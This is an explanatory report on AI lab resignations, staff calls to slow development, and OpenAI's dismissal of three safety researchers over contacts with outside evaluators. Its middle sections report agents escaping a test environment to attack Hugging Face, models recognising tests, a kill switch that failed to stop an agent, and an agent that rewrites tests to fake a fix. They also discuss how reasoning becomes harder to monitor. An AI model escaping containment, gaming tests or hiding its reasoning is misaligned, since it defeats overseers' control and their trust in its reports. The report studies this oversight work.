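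California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop the creation and distribution of such images (Law360, *Gibson Dunn Sullivan Cromwell Lead SpaceX XAI Merger*, 2026), and authorities in Canada, Britain and Brazil also opened inquiries. In April SpaceX warned prospective investors that it could lose access to some markets because of the investigations (The Star, *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*, 2026). By August it had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs (Swift, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, 2026). That sum covers several kinds of dispute besides the image scandal, including privacy and patent cases.

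Kim's lawyers call his concerns "remarkably prescient", but the complaint records no warning from him about sexualised images. He had complained about safety resources after xAI released an image generator in December 2024, and his specific warnings were about weapons and discrimination. The scandal supports his general claim that xAI released image tools without adequate safeguards, but it doesn't confirm his fears about biological weapons. Outsiders can't safely test those fears by trying to build a weapon from Grok's answers.

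### What a lawsuit can reveal

A complaint gives one side's story, but both sides may have to produce evidence in a lawsuit. Kim's lawyers could seek Ba's messages from the days before the dismissal, the August report and xAI's personnel records. They could also question Ba and Hendrycks under oath about the reasons Ba gave. xAI could demand Kim's messages and performance records, and might show that managers had planned to remove him before the September meeting. In Musk's case against OpenAI, for example, senior witnesses gave sworn accounts of a dispute that the company had described only briefly.

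xAI's first formal answer may add little, because California generally allows a defendant to deny an unsworn complaint in general terms without responding to each allegation. The useful evidence usually comes later, and a judge can keep confidential documents sealed. Many disputes never get that far. Employment contracts often require private arbitration, and Sayidali and colleagues say companies use such clauses to keep disputes out of view. Beiermeister does not appear to have sued, so OpenAI has not had to produce the file on her colleague's complaint.

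Suing also exposes the plaintiff. In a separate case over Grok's deepfakes, xAI asked a federal court to make the women suing it use their real names, according to Law360's *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al* (2026). Kim sued under his own name and already had another job. If he settles before the two sides exchange evidence, the public may never learn what reasons Ba gave Hendrycks that night.

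## Public resignations and the staff letter, 2023 to 2026

xAI dismissed Devin Kim and OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, so either company could put later criticism from them down to resentment. Other employees have resigned and used the resignation itself as a warning. They choose the date and the wording, and they give up a salary and often some equity, which makes a resignation a costly signal in the sense of Helen Toner's paper. The cost suggests that they believe what they say, though they may still be wrong. Once they leave, they also stop seeing test results and lose their say in decisions about a launch. Between 2023 and 2026 the reaction to such resignations changed a great deal, until a chief executive said publicly that he mostly agreed with the researcher who had just left his company.

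Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's LLMs, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did. He put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10% to 20%, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). He did not accuse Google of anything, and wrote on Twitter that it had acted very responsibly. Hinton was 75 and already famous, so he risked less than a younger researcher would have.

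Two researchers resigned publicly in February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team and posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he gave no specific reason for leaving, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He planned to study poetry. Readers could not tell from the letter whether he objected to any particular decision at Anthropic.

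Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, was much more specific when she announced her resignation in a *New York Times* article objecting to advertisements in ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew (2026), she argued that users had confided in the chatbot to an unprecedented degree and that OpenAI was following Facebook's path. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig expected the company to abandon such promises because of the money involved. Outsiders can check her prediction over the next few years, unlike Sharma's.

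Neither resignation attracted nearly as much attention as came later. Jan Leike's posts on leaving OpenAI in 2024 reached 6.1 million views, and Sharma's letter had about 1 million within two days.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the staff letter

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, a large group of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks through software tools) escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face without being told to. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic and OpenAI announced about a week apart that their models had reached real computer systems during tests, and both paused some evaluations, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

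Lichtenberg writes that a staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed the OpenAI incident that same month. A Greek news report, Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, summarises the letter's argument that industry, governments and society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, develop safeguards and strengthen oversight, but that competition made it hard for any one company to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. This request was milder than the 2023 pause letter's call for a six-month halt.

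In *Fortune* in September, Lichtenberg reported that more than 1,100 employees had signed, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported more than 1,300. The lower figure may be an older count. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his co-founder Jared Kaplan, as well as Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

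Only 13 people signed the right-to-warn letter in 2024, and all four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Two years later, OpenAI's chief scientist openly signed a letter about slowing down. The senior signatures effectively gave the 2026 letter the support of Anthropic's leaders and some of OpenAI's. They also made it less of a challenge to the companies, since an executive could sign a request for the option to slow down without promising to use it.

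### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. He worked on making models more capable through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he had expected Anthropic to be more open about safety than OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, he told his managers about his concerns and considered moving to a safety role, but decided that even safety work there "felt like being complicit in the race". Before leaving, he met Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo told him he was right to go.

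Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X on 8 September. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, which he said were racing towards AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". He said staff at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to reach self-improving AI first because nobody else would act responsibly. He also said executives at the companies spoke moderately to the press but expressed fear in private. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone by 2030.

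He thought the remedy might have to include a temporary ban on making models more capable, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Insider.gr reports that he considered Anthropic's efforts sincere but believed no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Coxon was more cautious in an interview the next day, described in Axios' *Scoop*. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and he did not claim to have seen it break a rule or hide a result. He worried about what it would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in supervising its models. He also said that models now routinely recognise when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour in tests harder to trust. His accusation that Anthropic was acting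 irresponsibly was therefore mostly about its taking part in the race at all.

### What he gave up, and why people listened

Coxon gave up equity by leaving Anthropic after four months, because employees have to stay six before any vests. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation that, Nolan reported, could approach $2 trillion. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He doesn't appear to have said how much the equity would have been worth. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had risked equity he had already earned.

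Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thought this protected the researcher from the accusation that he was calling for restraint while profiting from Anthropic's flotation. But he still owns equity in OpenAI, and a slowdown would probably reduce its value. If that equity influenced him at all, it gave him a reason to stay quiet.

His posts had more than 100 million views by the next morning, and by 13 September paddo counted 169 million for the first, 28 times as many as Leike's. One person can view a post several times, so fewer people than that read it. The publicity was partly planned. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before the posts appeared, which paddo considers normal for someone leaving with a message.

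Journalists offered several explanations for the difference. Lichtenberg pointed out that the public had turned against the data centres that AI companies were building. In one recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said it was not good to build them rapidly. Forlini thought the Hugging Face attack had given people a concrete example of AI going wrong. Lichtenberg also described an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief seeming more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true and false claims equally well, so the size of Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than Hinton or Sharma.

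Current employees also supported Coxon, which is better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI act as people intend (alignment science), wrote that Coxon was correct about what staff believed. His own estimate of the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade was above 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan that was clearly on track for controlling superhuman systems. His colleague Samuel Marks, also writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more concerned, and that researchers only had methods that "can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

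The three researchers were criticising the prospects of their employer, which was about to sell its shares, and there is no report that it punished them. A year earlier, Joshua Achiam had thought that mild public criticism of OpenAI might end his career. The researchers confirmed what people at Anthropic believed and feared, which outsiders couldn't have known for certain, but not that the fears were justified or that the company had been careless.

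### Amodei agrees and Altman partly agrees

Anthropic's first response was routine. It told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to paddo, who adds that OpenAI declined to comment. Then on 12 September Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Mint's *'World has to work together...'* lists its three proposals:

1. AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them and examine models from the early stages of training.
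2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreement on safety standards with authoritarian ones.

The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* reports that he said Coxon had described Anthropic as the most responsible company and was criticising the whole industry's speed. That reading is generous to Anthropic, because the post had named the company and said it was not acting responsibly. Amodei conceded a related point in an interview, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him in its headline as saying "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks.

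Amodei and Coxon disagreed about what to do. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He also warned on CNN that if Anthropic and its allies went too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology". Coxon had written in his posts that almost the same reasoning kept Anthropic in the race. If every company believes its rivals are less responsible, each has a reason to continue, however dangerous it thinks the work is. Amodei proposes that the companies slow down together. He could be right that one company stopping alone would achieve little, but his argument for continuing in the meantime depends on whether Anthropic is safer than its rivals, and its staff are not neutral judges of that.

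Altman does not seem to have answered Coxon directly, but he did reply to Amodei's essay. He agreed on the need to pace the frontier and wrote that this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in the preceding weeks. He also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". When Leike resigned in 2024, Altman and Greg Brockman had promised only to keep raising their safety work "to match the stakes of each new model", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

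By early October, Altman was resisting Anthropic's call for slower development and arguing that AI's benefits far outweighed risks such as scams and hacks, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026). *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) reports that in November he questioned Anthropic's approach and said the AI race needed greater caution. These positions are compatible, because someone can accept the risk of scams for the sake of progress and still fear losing control of a far more capable system. But they leave it unclear how much OpenAI would be willing to slow down.

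Coxon testified to the New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. "We do not know how to control any AI system yet," he said, as quoted in The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Council members were considering a "kill switch" to shut down AI systems that escaped control. Coxon thought this might help for a while but that the most advanced AI development had to slow down. Another bill would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies paid after a report. Kokotajlo also testified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them.

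### David Robinson and safety culture

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in an October 2026 essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had helped draft the preparedness framework, OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to *The Indian Express*, so he knew the company's safety procedures much better than Coxon knew Anthropic's.

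Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early example. The practice helps because users find faults that no internal test would have found, and the company can fix them while models are still fairly weak. Robinson argued that the models were no longer weak enough for this. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote. He described the attack on Hugging Face as typical of an industry that worked so fast and informally, and mentioned a later incident in which a kill switch failed to stop an agent.

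Robinson thought new rules would not be enough because the fault lay in OpenAI's culture, where staff were used to succeeding through confidence and expected to solve each problem as it arose. The Tom's Hardware article *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he felt he should have stayed to fight for a change in thinking, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company worked.

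He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one human error could not cause a disaster. Three safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts will all fail together only once in a million if their failures are independent, but once in 100 if the same weakness defeats all three. Engineers in those industries therefore work hard to keep the layers separate. This may be harder with AI, since a model that can recognise a test might get past several safeguards at once by behaving well.

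The comparison is also weak because nuclear power and aviation became safer partly by learning from disasters, including crashes that killed thousands of people over the decades. Their engineers also understand reactors and aircraft far better than anyone understands the inside of an LLM. Robinson argues that an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any meltdown, so AI companies cannot count on learning from it. He largely agrees that LLMs are less well understood, and he called for "new science" to keep autonomous systems under control. Until that exists, AI companies could borrow other industries' habits but not their precise risk calculations.

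OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Its pause of some training after the July attack is some evidence for this, but it fits Robinson's criticism equally well, because the company paused only after its agents had attacked someone. Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a new model after internal safety tests. This is better evidence for OpenAI, since it acted before the public could use the model.

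### The case against the warnings

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejected Amodei's proposal to slow down and called his concerns a "distraction". If experiments at AI companies had become unsafe, he said, "we have to shut the labs down", and he pointed out that the companies could face civil and criminal liability for what their agents did. He is stricter than Amodei in one respect, because he would close a dangerous laboratory rather than let it continue at a slower pace. Nvidia also sells most of the chips the companies use for training, so a general slowdown would hurt its business. The usual reply to his liability argument is that courts act after the damage, which is too late if the damage is irreversible. But the threat of a large penalty can make a company more careful beforehand.

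Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September 2026. Companies would not need to coordinate if each held back its own unsafe models. But Meta's chief AI scientist had signed the staff letter, which warned that competition made it difficult for companies to do this alone. Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back a model on its own, but it doesn't show that companies will keep doing so when they would lose their lead.

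In August David Sacks, until then the most prominent critic of Anthropic's motives, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026) that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation, one of Robinson's models, is an example.

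Other critics accepted that AI might be dangerous but thought Coxon had said too little. Forlini complained that he had provided no emails and no examples of executives ignoring a danger, and had named no project that a regulator could stop. Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist, accused him of "fomenting fear" and expected bad policy to follow. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle, because he had not revealed any non-public information about the practices that worried him.

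Krietzberg was mostly right about the term. Coxon is better described as a critic than as a whistleblower, the word Axios used. His statement about what executives said in private was inside information, but it concerned their beliefs more than their conduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so he may have had no hidden misconduct to disclose. Forlini credited him with making it easier for others to speak, including people who might feel they needed proof first.

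### Can anyone test an extinction warning?

Some critics call extinction warnings unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them, according to Financial Express. They have a strong point about the numbers, since nobody would survive to confirm a correct warning, and a safe decade would be only weak evidence against a 10% risk. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the risk of extinction over the next decade is 10% or zero. If the decade passes safely, their confidence in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because a safe decade was 90% likely even if that figure was right.

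The estimates also vary widely. Hubinger said above 10%, while Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, put the chance at about 50% in *Time* in October. The typical respondent in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers said 5%, or 10% when asked about losing control of AI. These are personal judgements, and repetition can make them seem more authoritative than they are. Financial Express, for example, presented Hubinger's figure as a warning from Anthropic.

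Amodei no longer likes such figures, though for a different reason. He told CNN that a 10% chance "sounds like it's a roll of the dice", but that the risk depends on choices companies and governments have yet to make. He thought it could be very low if they chose well and higher than 10% if they did not. A conditional estimate like this is more useful for deciding what to do, but it is no easier to check.

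Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, found the response of Anthropic's staff more shocking than the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he also recalled hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from AI that could rapidly improve itself. If the engineer did predict this, he or she was wrong, which is a reason to be suspicious of confident dates. Newport's title also contains a moral objection. If people believe their work has a 10% chance of killing everyone, they need a very good reason to continue it, and the usual one is that someone worse would do it instead.

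The warnings include smaller claims that people can test, which is the best answer to the charge that they are untestable. Researchers can measure how often models recognise tests or escape from them, and whether training methods keep unwanted behaviour from returning. Amodei has also made a prediction with a deadline. He wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. A series of clear failures of such predictions should lower confidence in the people who make them, though the failure of this one would not disprove the danger of extinction.

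Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when they estimate the chance of a meltdown at plants that have never had one. They combine the measured failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. Nobody has reliable measurements of that kind for AI, so a figure such as 10% deserves less confidence.

### What the companies changed

It is hard to credit Coxon with much of what the companies did, because OpenAI had already described a two-week training pause and tighter security controls by 18 August, three weeks before he resigned, and it gave the Hugging Face attack as the reason. Nolan writes that both companies had paused training partly in response to the staff letter. That may be true, but they were investigating break-ins by their own models at the time and would probably have had to pause anyway. The restraint was also limited, since on 28 August OpenAI started training a model it described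 as significantly more powerful than any it had released.

The clearest new commitment was to let independent evaluators work inside the companies. Amodei made it four days after Coxon's posts, and Altman matched it. The two chief executives had apparently been considering the subject for some time, and Pachocki had called for a slower pace two days before Coxon resigned, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The resignation may have increased the pressure on them to act, but it is unlikely to have produced the plan. The value of the commitment will depend on what the evaluators can see and publish. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn raised related doubts about the company's openness.

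Most of the other responses were endorsements. Amodei and Altman agreed that the industry should slow down, but limiting the rate of progress requires an agreement between companies, and no agreement appears to have set such a limit. The leading companies did sign a White House document promising to "self-police". No major company has adopted the temporary ban that Coxon suggested, and OpenAI has not publicly accepted Robinson's diagnosis of its culture. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, though he had already been calling for regulation before Coxon resigned.

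The July incidents are also the best evidence that the warnings had some substance. They showed that two leading companies could not reliably contain their models during tests, which supports Robinson's claims about weak safeguards and Marks's about weak methods of control. They are much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone by 2030. Hinton and Sharma gave their warnings before the attack, but these were too general for the attack to confirm. Coxon and Robinson spoke after the attack was public. Robinson added an insider's judgement that it was typical of how the industry worked. OpenAI could help people check that by publishing how often its safeguards have failed.

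## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, 2026

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Less than three weeks later the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside organisation that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, while the three say the company punished them for their safety work and their contact with outside researchers.

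### Why they wanted models to write out their reasoning

Balesni, 27, was working with people at other AI companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. Korbak, 32, had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Wang, 28, was a programme manager on the safety team. She had signed the July staff letter on slowing AI development, and the three say she coined the letter's term "pacing", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

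Before Balesni and Korbak joined OpenAI, they led a 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written intermediate reasoning to detect unwanted intentions or behaviour. Wang was a co-author, as were senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. If an agent asked to repair a program instead rewrites the test to hide the fault, the result may look like a successful repair, but the agent may have written in its chain of thought that changing the test would be easier. Much of what investigators learned about the Hugging Face attack came from such records.

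Chain-of-thought monitoring has weaknesses. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that nobody has established that a model's written steps fully match how it reaches its answer, and that poor training could teach a model to hide its intentions. But the main alternative, examining a model's internal activity, has produced few practical tools for supervising models. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that chain-of-thought monitoring might be one of the few effective ways to supervise AI that surpasses people.

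The three researchers worried about changes in how companies design models. An LLM passes information through a stack of layers and then produces a token, which is a word or part of one. In most models, the information passes through each layer once per token. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, a technique called recurrent depth, so it can do more work before it writes anything. A model that runs 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, and it needs less memory, but it may also write less for people to read.

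OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report on Astra that the model's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Understanding AI reports that in one independent test, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing out any steps were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model solved 20% of such tasks, Astra would solve about 68%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to critics that Astra's computation before each token was no more than about twice as deep as GPT-4's. He may well be right, but a modest change in depth can still accompany a large change in what a model can do without writing anything down. Critics mainly fear that later models will loop much more.

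If only one company gave up this technique, it would risk falling behind competitors that used it, so the three wanted the whole industry to commit to keeping models readable. Balesni said this work required talking to people outside OpenAI every day.

### The proposal and the METR inquiry

The *Wall Street Journal* gave the fullest account of what followed, in an article that Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid models that reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he circulated it inside the company and discussed it with a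 director and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, but its staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. METR published its report in late August.

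Greenblatt was therefore campaigning against a type of model design while OpenAI was letting him read its internal records for another purpose. This helps explain why the company suspected him when details of its designs reached the press, but it does not show that he misused his access.

### The leak investigation

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but said he also worried about starting a race towards models that nobody could monitor.

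Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Its security team questioned several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some of the three had set messages to disappear. OpenAI had another reason to worry about its secrets that month. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the recent arrest of a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at the company.

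A week after the phone inspections, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. The *Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. Free Press Journal dates them to the same day, but they may have happened slightly earlier.

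Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and told the *Journal* that he took confidentiality very seriously and never shared such information with reporters. His denial does not cover what the researchers may have told him, but they say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly accused any of the four of being The Information's source.

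### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's answer

In its first statement, on 1 October, OpenAI said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. The three then wrote a four-page letter to members of the board and OpenAI's safety committees, and published it on 8 October.

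The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers speak openly with their peers elsewhere. They also asked for clear rules on how staff could work with outside groups. They denied leaking to The Information and wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. No board member appears to have publicly confirmed or denied this coordination.

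One of the bodies they wrote to, the Safety and Security Committee, advises OpenAI's board on critical safety decisions. A month earlier, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had asked OpenAI when it told the committee about its agents' break-ins, and what role the committee had in overseeing the investigation and the work with independent auditors.

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a longer statement that OpenAI published on 9 October. In it, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They also agreed with the three researchers that the industry, including OpenAI, needed to commit to keeping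 models monitorable, and said that contracts with outside evaluators were nearly ready. They declined to discuss the dismissals further because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

In their first interview, two weeks later, Balesni and Korbak said OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests (Roose and Newton, 2026, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*).

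### What OpenAI told each of them

| | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared company secrets and removed sensitive details from documents | The same answer about Signal |
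| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access and failed to remove it when she asked | The access itself was not a problem |

OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It has not said publicly which policies, what information was involved or who received it. The three say it never gave them a written explanation either. They don't appear to have published Wang's requests to the IT department or Balesni's authorisation to speak to Greenblatt, both of which would support their account.

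Korbak wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had given him no details of what he had said or done. He and Balesni later told the *Journal* that company leaders had cited the two researchers' disappearing messages as one reason for dismissing them. These accounts are not fully consistent, though Korbak may have meant in the first that nobody had identified a particular message.

Wang's case is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's statements. She says that OpenAI gave her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year before her dismissal. By her account, her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own, and in September she opened a sensitive one by mistake, told the executive within minutes and did not share its contents. If she has left out nothing important, she made the kind of good-faith mistake that OpenAI claims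 to forgive, and the company is less forgiving than it says. OpenAI could object to how she used the access, but it has not said what she did.

### Applying the retaliation test

OpenAI knew about the researchers' safety work. Its chief scientist was in the channel where Balesni posted Greenblatt's proposal, and Korbak had criticised the company publicly. Why OpenAI dismissed the three is a separate question from whether the law, including California's SB 53, protected what they did.

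The timing gives their claim some support. OpenAI dismissed them about a month after The Information's story and probably within 90 days of Balesni's own proposal. Ganz and Koch would presume that a dismissal within 90 days was retaliation. But Korbak had been raising concerns for months, so the timing is weak evidence in his case. The leak investigation also came between the warnings and the dismissals, and it could have found real misconduct.

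OpenAI's public explanation has stayed broadly the same, although on 9 October it also cited an unspecified breach of trust. The company could reasonably give the three researchers different reasons if they did different things. It is more suspicious that an investigation into a press leak ended in three dismissals and no public finding about the leak. The investigators may have come across other violations, but an employer could also use a leak investigation to look for an excuse to dismiss someone.

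OpenAI's treatment of other employees would be more informative. The three wrote in their letter that nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed the July call to slow down, and there is no report that the company dismissed anyone else for signing. That supports OpenAI's claim that staff can disagree with it. Korbak had also posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. But few of the signatories would have worked as closely with METR or Greenblatt as the three did. If OpenAI kept other people who discussed work with outsiders on Signal, its rule about approved channels would not explain why it dismissed Korbak and Balesni. OpenAI has not said what happened to the other people its security team questioned.

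Evidence from outside the dispute is also missing. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. The best record of what the researchers told Greenblatt may have been in messages that have since disappeared, which would make it harder for OpenAI to prove a leak and for the researchers to disprove one. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his blog, TheZvi, that OpenAI might have legal and ethical reasons not to explain itself even if it acted properly. He adds that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 after he sent a document to outside researchers, said the company had at least told him which act was the problem.

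Retaliation is plausible but unproven in all three dismissals. Settling the dispute with the test would require OpenAI's investigation file and its record of comparable cases. OpenAI may also have had more than one motive.

### Informal contact and trade secrets

Outside evaluators often learn what to ask by talking informally with staff. A company can hand over every document requested and still conceal a problem the evaluator does not know about. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

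The same conversations can reveal trade secrets. A model's design may be worth a great deal to a competitor, and the company cannot make it secret again once an evaluator has passed it on. This risk is especially awkward for chain-of-thought monitoring, because design changes are part of what makes a model harder to monitor. An evaluator who knows nothing about the design can measure how readable a model's reasoning is now, but will struggle to judge whether the next model's will be less readable.

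Companies can manage this conflict with written rules on who may talk about what, and on which app. The three wrote that OpenAI needed to make its rules clear so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". If the rules were unclear when Korbak and Greenblatt were working together, a warning and a new policy would have been the more usual response to a breach. OpenAI says the rules were clear but has not published them.

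### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced an agreement with METR in October. According to the *Journal*, METR's staff were to get "employee-like access", including office space, hardware, and internal tools and systems. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except for categories it considered likely to leak, including model architectures. METR may therefore learn a great deal at Anthropic without hearing about the kind of design change that worried the three researchers at OpenAI.

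On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on that announcement, the evaluators' posts and Mowshowitz's summary of the terms.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with models, code, training data and monitoring records | Only approved employees and agreed questions |
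| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model saved during training, and records of its behaviour | One training run, with a second study not yet agreed |
| Transluce | Check the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site, with tests, results and some unreleased models | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
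| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own staff |

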